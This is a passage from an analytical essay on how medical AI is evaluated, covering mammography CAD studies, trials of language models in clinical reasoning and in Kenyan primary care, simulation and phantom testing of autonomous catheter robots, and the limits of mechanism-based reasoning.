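A system that is accurate on stored records can also be less accurate on new patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, give the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system used in more than half of American hospitals. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

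Reader studies, which test clinicians as well as the AI, are common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and in 42 of them the clinicians either read the same cases both ways or took part in a study with multiple readers. Researchers usually leave some weeks between the two readings so that the clinicians forget the cases. They also tend to include a far higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic would see. A radiologist who expects cancer in one of every three mammograms will probably read them differently from one who expects it in one of every 150.

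A prospective paired study deals with that problem by using new patients as they arrive. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists and an AI program read each mammogram. The radiologists did not see the program's result. If the program's score was high enough, a panel discussed the case even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could then work out how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found. But each woman had the benefit of all three readers, so the study could not show how many interval cancers would have occurred if the clinic had dropped one of them.

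Pairing is also impossible for some tasks. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, point out that doctors usually remove the growths they find during a colonoscopy, so nobody can look for the same growths again with AI. Catheter treatment has the same limitation, so a randomised trial is the natural design for a direct comparison.

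If a trial randomises individual patients, the same doctor may treat some with AI and others without it, and what the doctor learns from the AI may affect the care of both groups. To avoid this, researchers can randomise whole hospitals, or introduce the AI at all of them in stages, which *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart-imaging research, calls a stepped-wedge design. Both approaches need a larger trial than randomising individual patients would, because the data are clustered by hospital.

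A randomised trial may also test something other than what a developer claims. In ScreenTrustMRI, an AI tool picked out women whose mammograms looked clear but who had a high risk score, and researchers randomly chose which of those who agreed to take part would have an MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* gives the main outcome as advanced cancer over 27 months, with the number of cancers found by MRI reported earlier. The trial therefore tests whether MRI helps the women the AI selected, not whether the AI selects them as well as a radiologist would.

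### Computer-aided detection in mammography

An earlier type of mammography software, computer-aided detection (CAD), looked good in early studies but disappointed in practice. The FDA approved the first CAD system in 1998. The radiologist read the mammogram, the software marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist then looked again.

In *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (2001), Freer and Ulissey reported on 12,860 mammograms that radiologists read first without the marks made by computer-aided detection (CAD) software and then with them. The number of cancers found rose almost 20%, from 41 to 49. The share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, which seemed acceptable. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, paid extra for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms that Medicare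 covered.

Fenton and colleagues then compared 43 American centres in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), using about 429,000 mammograms. At the seven centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%. The detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Lehman and colleagues found similar results with newer digital equipment in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015). Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with and without CAD, and sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without.

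The design of the early study helps explain the gap. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists recorded a reading before they saw the marks, so the software could increase the number of cancers detected but not reduce it. In ordinary work, a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may search less carefully, and one who has dismissed hundreds of false marks may dismiss a true one.

Neither of the later studies was randomised, and centres that bought CAD may have differed from those that did not. Still, samples of this size should have shown a true 20% gain in detection.

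CAD seems to have been a poor addition to a single reader but a reasonable substitute for a second one. In Britain, where double reading is standard, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert et al., 2008) compared reading by two radiologists with reading by one radiologist using CAD, on the same mammograms from about 28,000 women. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD found 198, although CAD led to slightly more recalls (3.9% against 3.4%). Evidence of non-inferiority therefore applies to a way of using the software as much as to the software itself, which is one reason to value MASAI, where radiologists worked with the AI as they would in a real programme.

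### Randomised trials on written cases and actors

Many recent randomised trials of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, involve no patients. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

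Other researchers use actors as patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tu and colleagues tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google. For each of 159 scenarios, an actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 family doctors by text chat, in random order. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher than the family doctors on 30 of 32 aspects of the consultation.

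These trials are hard to rank. A reviewer going by the label "randomised trial" might put them at Level 2 in the Oxford table, alongside MASAI. Because doctors were randomly assigned to use GPT-4, much higher scores in that group would not have been due to keener doctors choosing to use it. The trial by Goh and colleagues is therefore good evidence about how GPT-4 affects doctors' scores on such cases.

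A claim about patients requires several further inferences. The facts in a written case have already been selected, whereas a real patient may forget to mention the important symptom or may mention many unimportant ones. An actor playing a patient knows the script and has no illness that could worsen overnight. Doctors may also be less careful, or more willing to experiment, when a mistake cannot harm anyone. Text chat also puts family doctors at a disadvantage because they normally see and examine their patients.

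The outcome is also hard to interpret. The 95% interval in the GPT-4 trial ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the doctors with GPT-4 would have met a non-inferiority margin of 5 points if anyone had set one. But nobody can say what 5 points on a scoring sheet would mean in missed diagnoses or deaths. Under GRADE, reviewers would have to lower the certainty of the evidence because both the population and the outcome are indirect. As evidence about patients, these trials rank close to mechanism-based reasoning.

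The recent safety review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes only studies of real patient encounters and excludes simulations and written cases.

Written cases have uses that trials with patients lack. Researchers can include rare and dangerous conditions, give every participant the same case and know the right answer. They can also examine mistakes that would be unethical to allow with real patients. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which includes a randomised study of doctors and AI working on consultation cases, reports that most of the potential for harm came from things the models left out. A hospital planning a trial with patients would do well to watch for such omissions. The paper also calls for studies of doctors and AI working together in conditions closer to real use.

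### A language model with real patients

One such trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested a language model at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, used an electronic record with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the notes as the officer typed them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The researchers randomised 103 officers rather than patients, because an officer could not easily forget the tool's advice from one consultation to the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks.

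The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, for example a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the result leaned towards AI, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because the direction changed with the adjustment, neither direction deserves much confidence. The change probably reflects how unevenly the clinics' patients were split between the groups. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585.

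The adjusted estimates ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. These estimates do not establish that the tool is non-inferior, even if few people would object to one additional failure in 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures and set no non-inferiority margin. They rightly warn readers not to treat the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. There were only 33 serious adverse events in the whole trial, including six deaths, and simulations suggested that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

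Similar results in the two groups are also harder to interpret because the officers often did not fully follow the tool's advice, so it could hardly have done much good or harm. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed it fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573. The experts considered the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice justified in 284 cases.

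The trial also shows that a surrogate outcome can improve without a clear benefit to patients. The experts were considerably more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the tool, so measuring only the notes would have made the tool look successful. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a change in the notes is easier to attribute to the model, but deaths matter more and have many other causes.

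The Kenyan result is more useful than any number of written cases for deciding whether to offer this tool to clinical officers. It doesn't show whether the tool could replace the officers, because a person made the decisions in both groups.

### What trials of medical AI have tested

Han and colleagues' search, which ran up to November 2023, found 86 randomised trials of AI used in patients' actual care. Only five tested non-inferiority, and all five showed it. In three, AI alone was non-inferior to clinicians, and in two, clinicians with AI were non-inferior to clinicians without it. The main outcomes concerned the management of care in two trials, patients' behaviour or symptoms in two, and diagnostic performance in one.

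The other 81 trials aimed to show an improvement, and 65 succeeded. Han and colleagues suspect that this high success rate may partly reflect unpublished failures. Of the 86 trials, 46 measured diagnostic yield or performance as their main outcome, and 54 took place at a single centre. Only eight compared AI alone with clinicians. AI did better in three, was non-inferior in three, did not differ significantly from clinicians in one and did significantly worse in one.

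Of the 52 trials that reported AI's effect on time, 18 found that it saved time and 13 found that it added time. AI saved time in all five radiology trials that measured it, but in gastroenterology it lengthened procedures more often than it shortened them.

The number of trials has grown quickly since then. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) found 73 trials of generative AI alone, nearly all testing language models. The median trial had only 100 participants, and 17 of the 74 reports described trials on written or standardised cases. Heart medicine has much larger trials. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* covers 31 of them, with nearly 1.7 million patients in total.

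Few of these trials concern products on the market. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked at 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and could link only 34 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The true numbers may be higher, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and could have missed any that started after a device went on sale.

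Reports of harms are the weakest part of the literature. In preliminary searches for *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a plan for a systematic review, Kale found that trial reports often do not mention adverse events at all. Kale separates AI errors (wrong outputs) from patient harm (injury). Trials should count both, because a radiologist may catch an error before it hurts anyone, and a correct output can still lead to harm if it prompts risky, unnecessary treatment.

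Later reviews also found gaps in the reporting of errors and harms. Only 27 of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues examined gave a full account of the AI's errors and how the researchers had looked for them. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covers 11 studies. Researchers had planned to monitor adverse events in two of them, and none of the 11 reported how often clinicians overruled the AI. A claim of non-inferiority on diagnosis is incomplete if nobody recorded whether patients came to harm, and an absence of reported harms is weak evidence of safety unless researchers looked for them.

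### Software that changes faster than trials

MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A newer version existed by the time the trial's main results came out in January 2026, and a hospital that buys the product today will probably not get the version tested. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for the same reason. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. Developers may reasonably ask why they should run a trial if every trial's results are out of date when published.

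A trial result can sometimes carry over to a new version of an AI system. The study of Transpara versions compared 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 1.7 to 87.1%. For interval cancers the figures were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In a programme that works like MASAI, the newer version would therefore send more cancers to two radiologists. There is no obvious reason to expect more interval cancers, and little reason to expect fewer, since the newer version was no better at spotting the cancers that radiologists had missed.

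This argument works because both versions analyze the same stored mammograms and the radiologists' role does not change. It is weaker if an update also changes how the software presents its findings, because radiologists may then respond differently. It would be weaker still for a catheter system, because each movement affects what happens next.

Under an FDA predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer specifies in advance which updates it intends to make and how it will test each one, and can then make them without a new application. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* describes such plans as a partial answer for software that keeps learning. The tests should compare each update with the version tested in the trial to guard against biocreep.

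Such rules are harder to apply to language models. Half of the reports in the review by Ko and colleagues were about off-the-shelf commercial products, which the supplier can change or withdraw at any time. Only 17 of the 74 reports fully described the version used, and without that description nobody can tell whether the model in a hospital is the one from the trial.

Trials can also become faster. The Kenyan team enrolled almost 10,000 patients in 12 weeks because the tool, the random assignment and much of the data were already in the clinics' record system. MASAI ran within a national screening programme. Angus (2025), in a report on AI in medicine from a meeting held by the medical journal JAMA, argues that better health for all depends on a system that can quickly produce reliable knowledge about the effects of these tools. A screening programme that adopts AI could, for instance, keep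 randomly assigning a small share of women to double reading, so that each new version of the AI has a current comparison group. Trials will still be slow when the outcome takes time to appear, as with interval cancers, which take two years.

Monitoring after release is the usual fallback, and it catches large failures well. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study which found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices. Small losses are much harder to see. Suppose a clinic screens 20,000 women a year and its interval cancer rate rises by MASAI's full margin of 20%, from 1.76 to 2.11 per 1,000. The clinic would have about 42 interval cancers a year instead of 35, but chance alone could easily put the yearly count anywhere from 24 to 47, so nobody would notice the increase.

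Monitoring also depends on people who have other work to do. Radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* most often complained that they had no time or money set aside for it, and one had done it unpaid. Some departments give their staff a button to record disagreement with the AI, but not everyone uses it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many reports filed as software malfunctions in the American database of device problems described mistakes by technicians or analysts. Even a perfect record of problems with an AI system would lack a comparator, so it could not show whether clinicians working without the system would have had fewer.

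## Why simulation and phantom studies rank low

Most of the evidence on autonomous catheters still comes from simulations and phantoms. To get from a phantom result to the claim that patients would do no worse with the machine than with a specialist, a reader has to accept five assumptions:

- The model behaves like a patient's arteries.
- The machine can sense in a patient what it sensed on the bench.
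- The clinicians in the comparison worked as they normally do.
- Reaching the target in the model predicts how patients fare.
- The experiment would have revealed rare but serious harms.

If any of these five assumptions is wrong, the claim may be wrong too. If each had an illustrative 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. A conclusion can therefore be doubtful even when each assumption behind it is fairly safe. A randomised trial in patients needs fewer assumptions because the arteries, the X-ray images and the outcomes are real.

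### The heart rhythm drugs

The Oxford table lists this kind of inference as mechanism-based reasoning. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes it as a chain, or web, of inferences that links a treatment to an outcome patients care about. A correct account of one mechanism is not evidence that the treatment helps until someone connects it with everything else that happens between the treatment and the outcome.

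The best-known failure of such reasoning involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats, and doctors believed these could lead to sudden death. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide reduced the extra beats, so it seemed they would save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the expected mechanism was working in the participants. They assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent reappraisal, puts the risk of death at 2.5 times that on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the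 problem of extrapolation*, attribute the deaths to a mechanism nobody had suspected.

According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), earlier records of more than 3,000 patients showed no sign of this harm, which the trial detected with about a quarter as many people on the drugs. A likely reason is that CAST had a placebo group. When someone dies soon after a heart attack, the obvious explanation is the heart attack, and only a comparison shows that there are too many such deaths. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people each year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War.

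A plausible mechanism can mislead even when studies of patients seem to confirm it. Researchers thought oestrogen would protect women's hearts, partly because it lowers fat levels in the blood. One study compared the records of 2,656 women who took hormone replacement therapy with those of 3,437 who did not, and found fewer deaths among those who took it. A randomised trial later suggested that the therapy made women more likely to die of heart disease or stroke. Some researchers still think it helps women in their fifties. But Howick points out that in the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones can hardly have caused that difference, so the two groups probably differed in other ways.

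In catheter research, getting a wire to its target is a surrogate outcome, like suppressing irregular heartbeats in drug trials. It is quick to measure and clearly relevant, but a machine could do it very well and still harm patients in ways nobody had measured.

Trial results can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly applied CAST's result to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. A trial of a catheter robot in stroke patients would likewise not establish how well the robot works in the heart's arteries.

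### Pulsing blood, real tissue and plastic

One experiment shows how much a single property of a living artery can matter. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based endovascular navigation through the use of non-rigid registration*, used three silicone models of the aortic arch, one healthy, one with a bulge and one with a narrowing. An experienced surgeon demonstrated the task, and software adapted the surgeon's movements in one model to fit the shape of another. A robot then made the adapted movements with the catheter while a person handled the guidewire. A run succeeded if the catheter's tip ended within 2 mm of the target.

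In dry models, all 18 runs succeeded. With a steady flow of liquid, 17 of 18 did (94.4%), but when the researchers made the flow pulse, as blood does, ten did (55.6%). The fall was steeper when the software had learned from two beginners instead of the surgeon, from 34 of 36 runs to 13 of 36.

The 2 mm rule may exaggerate the fall, because the surgeon-trained system still entered the correct artery in 17 of 18 runs with pulsing flow. Newer systems also adjust to the wire's position, and may cope better than a robot that carries out a planned movement. Still, nobody could have predicted the size of the fall from the dry runs, and a living artery differs from dry silicone in many other ways. It stretches, it may contain hard or crumbling deposits, and in a stroke patient it contains a clot.

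Results in real tissue have been poor so far. Karstensen and colleagues trained their software in a simulation, then tested it in the veins of a pig's liver. It reached its target in 30% of attempts, according to the 2023 review *Artificial intelligence in the autonomous navigation of endovascular interventions*. The system and task differed from those in the phantom studies, so the gap between their results and this 30% does not measure how much performance drops from silicone to tissue.

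Two experiments with the same system on the same arteries give a better measure, though only of the step from simulation to phantom. In a study published in February 2026, Robertshaw and colleagues at King's College London trained software to steer a guidewire and catheter through a virtual copy of one patient's arteries. It steered them from the groin into the left neck artery in all 50 simulated runs, but failed in all ten runs on a phantom, a plastic copy of the same arteries. On the right side, where the turn is easier, it succeeded in every run in both settings, but took about 250 seconds on the phantom and 40 in the simulation. Much of the extra time came from a pause after each movement to let the robot finish moving and keep its motors from overheating.

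The team had already adjusted the friction and stiffness of the simulated wire to match a real one. They suspect that the remaining differences in friction and instruments explain the failures on the left. If a careful simulation can differ this much from a plastic tube, it can also differ from an artery, whose properties are much harder to measure.

### Familiar and unfamiliar arteries

Patients' arteries also differ from one another. In April 2026, Robertshaw and colleagues published a second study, which tested two kinds of software in simulated arteries that were new to both, and then on a phantom. One used a world model, learning to predict the effect of each movement and planning a short way ahead. The other, soft actor-critic, learned which movements tended to work without building such a model. The researchers divided the route from the groin to the internal carotid artery, which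 carries blood from the neck to the brain, into stretches. They tested each program on each stretch 50 times in simulation and five times on the phantom.

| Stretch of the route | World model, simulation | Soft actor-critic, simulation | World model, phantom | Soft actor-critic, phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelvis to upper chest | 94% | 94% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chest to right neck artery | 52% | 8% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
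| Right neck artery to internal carotid | 66% | 54% | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest to left neck artery | 38% | 8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Left neck artery to internal carotid | 38% | 16% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All stretches | 58% | 36% | 68% | 60% |

Both programs did better on the phantom than in the simulation, although the phantom should have been the harder test. However, the phantom copied an anatomy from the training set, while the five simulated anatomies were new. For the world model, the whole gap comes from the stretch between the left neck artery and the internal carotid, where it succeeded in 38% of simulated runs and all five phantom runs. Without that stretch, its success rates were about 63% in the simulation and 60% on the phantom. The stretch may have been easy in this patient, or the software may have learned it in training, and one phantom is not enough to tell which.

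The simulated result is therefore a better guide to how the software would perform in a new patient, even though the phantom was a physical object under a real X-ray machine. Using a phantom instead of a simulation makes the imaging more realistic, but it can make the test less realistic in another way if the researchers print a familiar anatomy.

An earlier simulation gives a rough idea of how much familiarity helps. In *World Model for AI Autonomous Navigation in Mechanical Thrombectomy*, Robertshaw, Granados and colleagues (2025) trained and tested the same kind of software on the same ten anatomies, and it succeeded in 65% of runs. In the April study, the researchers compare this with the 58% on new anatomies, find no significant difference (p = 0.111) and suggest that the software generalises with little loss. But if the 250 runs in each group are treated as independent, the 95% interval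 for the loss is about −2 to +16 percentage points, and a 16-point loss would matter a great deal to patients. The two simulations also used different catheters, so familiarity was not the only difference.

### What the machine can see

In several of the older experiments, software located the wire using video from a camera above a transparent model, which would not work in a patient because a camera cannot see through the body. In others, including the one by Chi and colleagues, the catheter had an electromagnetic sensor in its tip. This could work inside a body, but according to the 2023 review, hospitals would need special catheters, new equipment and extra training.

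The King's College team has since dealt with the most obvious part of this problem. In the February study, they put the phantom in glycerine, which bends light much as the clear plastic does, so that an overhead camera had a good view of the instruments. In the April study, they replaced the camera with the kind of mobile X-ray machine that hospitals use, and software tracked the tip of the wire in the images.

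X-ray images of a patient are harder to read than images of a bare plastic vessel because bones overlap the instruments, and the patient breathes and may move. In both studies, the software received only the coordinates of the target and of a few points near the end of the wire. If the tracking were wrong, the software would have little else to rely on, whereas a person can look at a confusing image and wait.

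A machine that must locate the wire before every movement may also need more X-rays. Doctors usually switch the beam on and off during a procedure, while Karstensen and colleagues' system used continuous imaging at 7.5 pictures per second in the pig's liver. The patient's radiation dose would be an outcome to measure in a trial, but researchers testing on a plastic model have no reason to worry about it.

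### Who the machine has to beat

Systems have been both faster and slower than manual operation. The 2023 review reports that one system reached targets in a model of a heart artery in about 9 seconds, compared with 82 by hand. Another took 121 seconds in a model of the aortic arch, compared with 75 by hand. In another aortic arch experiment, the system took 52 seconds, compared with 6 by hand.

Differences in the machines' skill probably explain only part of this. Researchers started and stopped timing at different points and chose different targets. In some of the studies, the human operators also had to use an experimental robot that they had never used in a clinic. Such robots did not transmit the feel of a wire rubbing against the vessel wall, which doctors rely on when they work by hand.

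Researchers can measure this handicap by having the same people work both ways. In *Impact of robotic assistance on the learning curve in endovascular interventions*, three radiologists who were new to the robot alternated between using it and steering by hand, with six attempts at each of three positions in a phantom. They ranged from a beginner to an expert with ten years' experience, which also helps separate the effect of the robot from the effect of skill.

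The February study shows how much the straight catheter limited an expert. A specialist with ten years as a consultant used it on the same phantom and reached the right neck artery in all ten attempts but the left one in only two.

This would be a weak clinical comparison even on the right, and Robertshaw and colleagues did not intend it as one. The software also succeeded in all ten runs there, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to 69%.

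### Reaching the target and helping the patient

The success rates in the April study, including the headline 68%, are averages over separate stretches. They do not give any patient's chance of success, because the machine would have to complete every stretch of the route in a row. On the phantom, the world model succeeded in five of five, three of five and four of five runs on the three stretches to the right internal carotid. If success on one stretch does not affect the next, it would complete the whole route about 48% of the time (1.0 × 0.6 × 0.8). The same calculation gives 0% for the left side.

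For unfamiliar anatomies in the simulation, the same calculation gives about 32% on the right and 14% on the left. This is only a rough guide, because when the software starts well in an easy anatomy, it might also be more likely to finish the route. In the February study, the researchers did test the complete route in the simulation. The version trained on ten anatomies succeeded in 66% of runs on the right and 46% on the left, but in anatomies from its training.

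Even a completed run would be only the first phase of a thrombectomy. A person or machine then has to pass finer instruments through the catheter to reach and remove the clot before blood can return to the brain.

The world model took an average of 111 seconds to complete a stretch of the phantom, compared with 66 seconds for the other program. Robertshaw and colleagues argue that such differences hardly matter if the machine saves the hours it takes to transfer a patient to another hospital. That seems right, provided the machine can replace the transfer. If it fails half the time in a hospital without a specialist, it could lose far more time than it saves.

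### Harms that a phantom cannot show

A phantom made of hard plastic does not bleed or tear, and if it contains no clot, no fragments can break off and drift into the brain. Researchers would see none of these injuries no matter how many runs they did. Even if a phantom could be perforated and the true rate were 1%, there would be only a 22% chance of seeing a perforation in 25 runs.

Researchers therefore use force as a surrogate for injury. In the simulated part of the April study, the world model's wire pressed on the vessel wall with an average force of 0.15 newtons, and the peak force in a run averaged 0.55 newtons. Both averages are encouraging because they are below 1.5 newtons, a proposed threshold for rupturing a vessel. *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels* suggests that developers may be able to lower the average force further by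 including force in the reward that the software learns from.

But the April forces come from a simulation with rigid walls, and the team did not measure force on the phantom. A single threshold is also unlikely to suit everyone, since diseased arteries can be much weaker than healthy ones. Even without rupturing an artery, too much pressure can damage its lining or make it contract, and a wire may dislodge a fragment from a diseased wall.

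Chi and colleagues measured force on a phantom by mounting it on a sensor. Their robot applied a third less force on average than four expert operators working by hand. But the comparison used a dry phantom, and the system's success rate had dropped sharply once the flow pulsed. Nobody knows whether the robot would still have applied less force than the experts under pulsing flow.

A success rate also treats all failures alike. Of the world model's eight failures on the phantom, four occurred because time ran out. In another, the instrument left the phantom through the opening at the start of the aorta, which in a patient leads to the heart. This happened twice with the other program. A machine that stops and waits for help when stuck may be acceptable at a success rate that would be alarming in one that pushes into the heart.

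### Why 25 runs are not 25 patients

The world model succeeded in 17 of 25 phantom runs and soft actor-critic in 15 of 25. The difference is 8 percentage points, but its 95% interval, by the standard calculation, runs from about −18.5 to +34.5, so the world model could be much better or a good deal worse. Robertshaw and colleagues call the two success rates comparable, but these data could not establish non-inferiority even with a generous margin of 15 points.

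The 25 runs contain little information, as the table of results by stretch shows. On three of the five stretches, the two programs had identical results, either five successes or five failures. The whole difference comes from the other two stretches, where the world model succeeded in seven of ten runs and soft actor-critic in five.

These all-or-nothing results also show that the runs were not independent. If each run had an independent 68% chance of success, five failures in a row on a given stretch would have happened about once in 300 times. The shape of the vessel mostly determined the outcome. A program that cannot make a particular turn with a particular catheter will fail all five attempts for the same reason.

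The same applies to patients. Suppose researchers test a machine on k anatomies, with m runs on each. The variance of the average success rate, which determines the width of the confidence interval, is roughly:

s² ÷ k + w ÷ (k × m)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true success rate across patients' anatomies, and w is the variance of a single run within one anatomy. More runs per anatomy reduce only the second part. With a single phantom, k is 1, so the first part stays at s² no matter how many runs there are.

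Suppose a machine succeeds 95% of the time in half of all patients and 35% of the time in the other half, for an average of 65%. A phantom that copies one patient's arteries will give a success rate of about 95% or about 35%. A thousand runs would make that figure precise, but it would still be about 30 points from the average.

Testing several anatomies helps, but less than one might expect from the number of runs. With the same machine, 250 runs spread over five anatomies would give an average accurate to within about 6 points either way if every run were independent. The true uncertainty would be closer to 27 points, because the researchers would have sampled only five patients' arteries. The simulated part of the April study has this structure. Its comparison between the two programs is more trustworthy than either success rate alone, because both were tested on the same five anatomies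 and some of the variation cancels out.

For the same money, researchers would therefore learn far more from ten runs on each of 20 phantoms than from 200 runs on one. They would also have to choose anatomies that resemble those of the patients they hope to treat. Of the 15 anatomies in the April study, 13 had the simplest type of aortic arch, so even a larger study drawn from the same mix would include few difficult arches.

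### How far better models could help

More and better phantoms would make the first assumption safer, but researchers would still have to show that the phantoms behave like arteries. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. To know that a model resembles the real thing in the ways that matter, you need to know how the real thing behaves, and if you know that, you may not need the model.

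Steel tries to avoid this problem by comparing only the stages of a process where the model and the target are likely to differ. Aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer, has very different effects in rats and mice. Researchers found that mice are extremely good at detoxifying it at one stage, while rats and humans are not, and concluded that rats are the better guide to the risk in humans. Howick and colleagues reply that this comparison required human data, which made the animal work redundant. They add that researchers can never be sure they have compared all the stages that matter.

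Steel seems to be right that phantoms are not redundant. Engineers could measure the friction between a wire and a piece of artery without letting a machine treat anyone. A phantom with the same friction would show how that friction combines with the bends, the catheter and the software, which nobody could work out from the friction alone. But Howick and colleagues are right that something important may be missing from the comparison. The King's College team adjusted both friction and stiffness, and their simulation still gave the wrong result for the left neck artery.

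Robots that already treat patients offer another way to check whether phantom results carry over to patients. For example, researchers can test a dental implant robot on a plastic jaw and in a patient, and measure how far each implant ends up from its planned position. Close agreement would show that phantom results can carry over. It would be weak support for catheter robots, however, because arteries are flexible, unlike jawbones.

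Howick would accept reasoning from mechanisms as evidence if researchers have identified the mechanisms between the treatment and the outcome, know how the treatment affects them, and allow for the body's complexity and unpredictable responses. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) sets out much the same rule. Howick's example is radiotherapy for a large goitre, a swollen thyroid gland that presses on the windpipe. Clinical studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction obviously makes breathing easier. Researchers ran a trial anyway, and patients did breathe better.

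The goitre argument works because the studies of patients left only one short step to inference, whereas a phantom study leaves every step in the patient's body to inference. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* quotes the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who says that countless treatments made scientific sense, and sometimes worked in the laboratory or in animals, but did nothing for people.

Aronson, Auker‐Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, defend an approach called EBM+, in which reviewers systematically consider studies of mechanisms alongside clinical studies. This would give phantom experiments a larger role once there were clinical studies. If a trial found that a catheter robot did well, phantom tests could help reviewers explain why and judge whether the result would hold for patients with more twisted arteries. Without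 clinical studies, even EBM+ gives little reason to believe that patients would do as well with the robot as with a specialist.

A good first comparison in patients would make the chain much shorter, even if it was too small to measure disability or death. It might show, for example, that a robot opened blocked arteries as often and as quickly as specialists did. Trials have already shown that patients benefit when specialists perform thrombectomy, so the step from an open artery to a better recovery would resemble the last step in the goitre example. Researchers would still have to rule out extra injuries, the part of the reasoning that failed with the heart rhythm drugs.

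## When simulation is accepted as evidence

Researchers can fit a computer simulation to measurements from hundreds of patients and then check its predictions against data from other patients. A simulation that passes such checks deserves more trust than a test in a plastic artery that nobody has compared with a real one, yet the European ranking for devices puts all preclinical and bench testing in its lowest rank. The best argument for ranking some simulations higher is that they have already proved useful. In 2008, the FDA let researchers start a trial in people with diabetes based on simulated tests alone. In 2018, FDA scientists published a simulated trial of breast imaging that reached the same overall conclusion as a real one.

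### The diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin can make a person unconscious. An artificial pancreas connects a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump, and software sets the dose. As with a catheter robot, researchers cannot test this software on stored records.

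Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test this kind of software. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual people, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Each is a set of equations for how food, insulin and glucose move through the body, with 26 adjustable numbers, such as how strongly the person responds to insulin. The team chose these numbers to cover the range found in real patients. The simulator also copies the faults of real sensors and pumps. Sensor readings are noisy and badly calibrated and lag behind blood glucose, and pumped insulin takes time to reach the blood.

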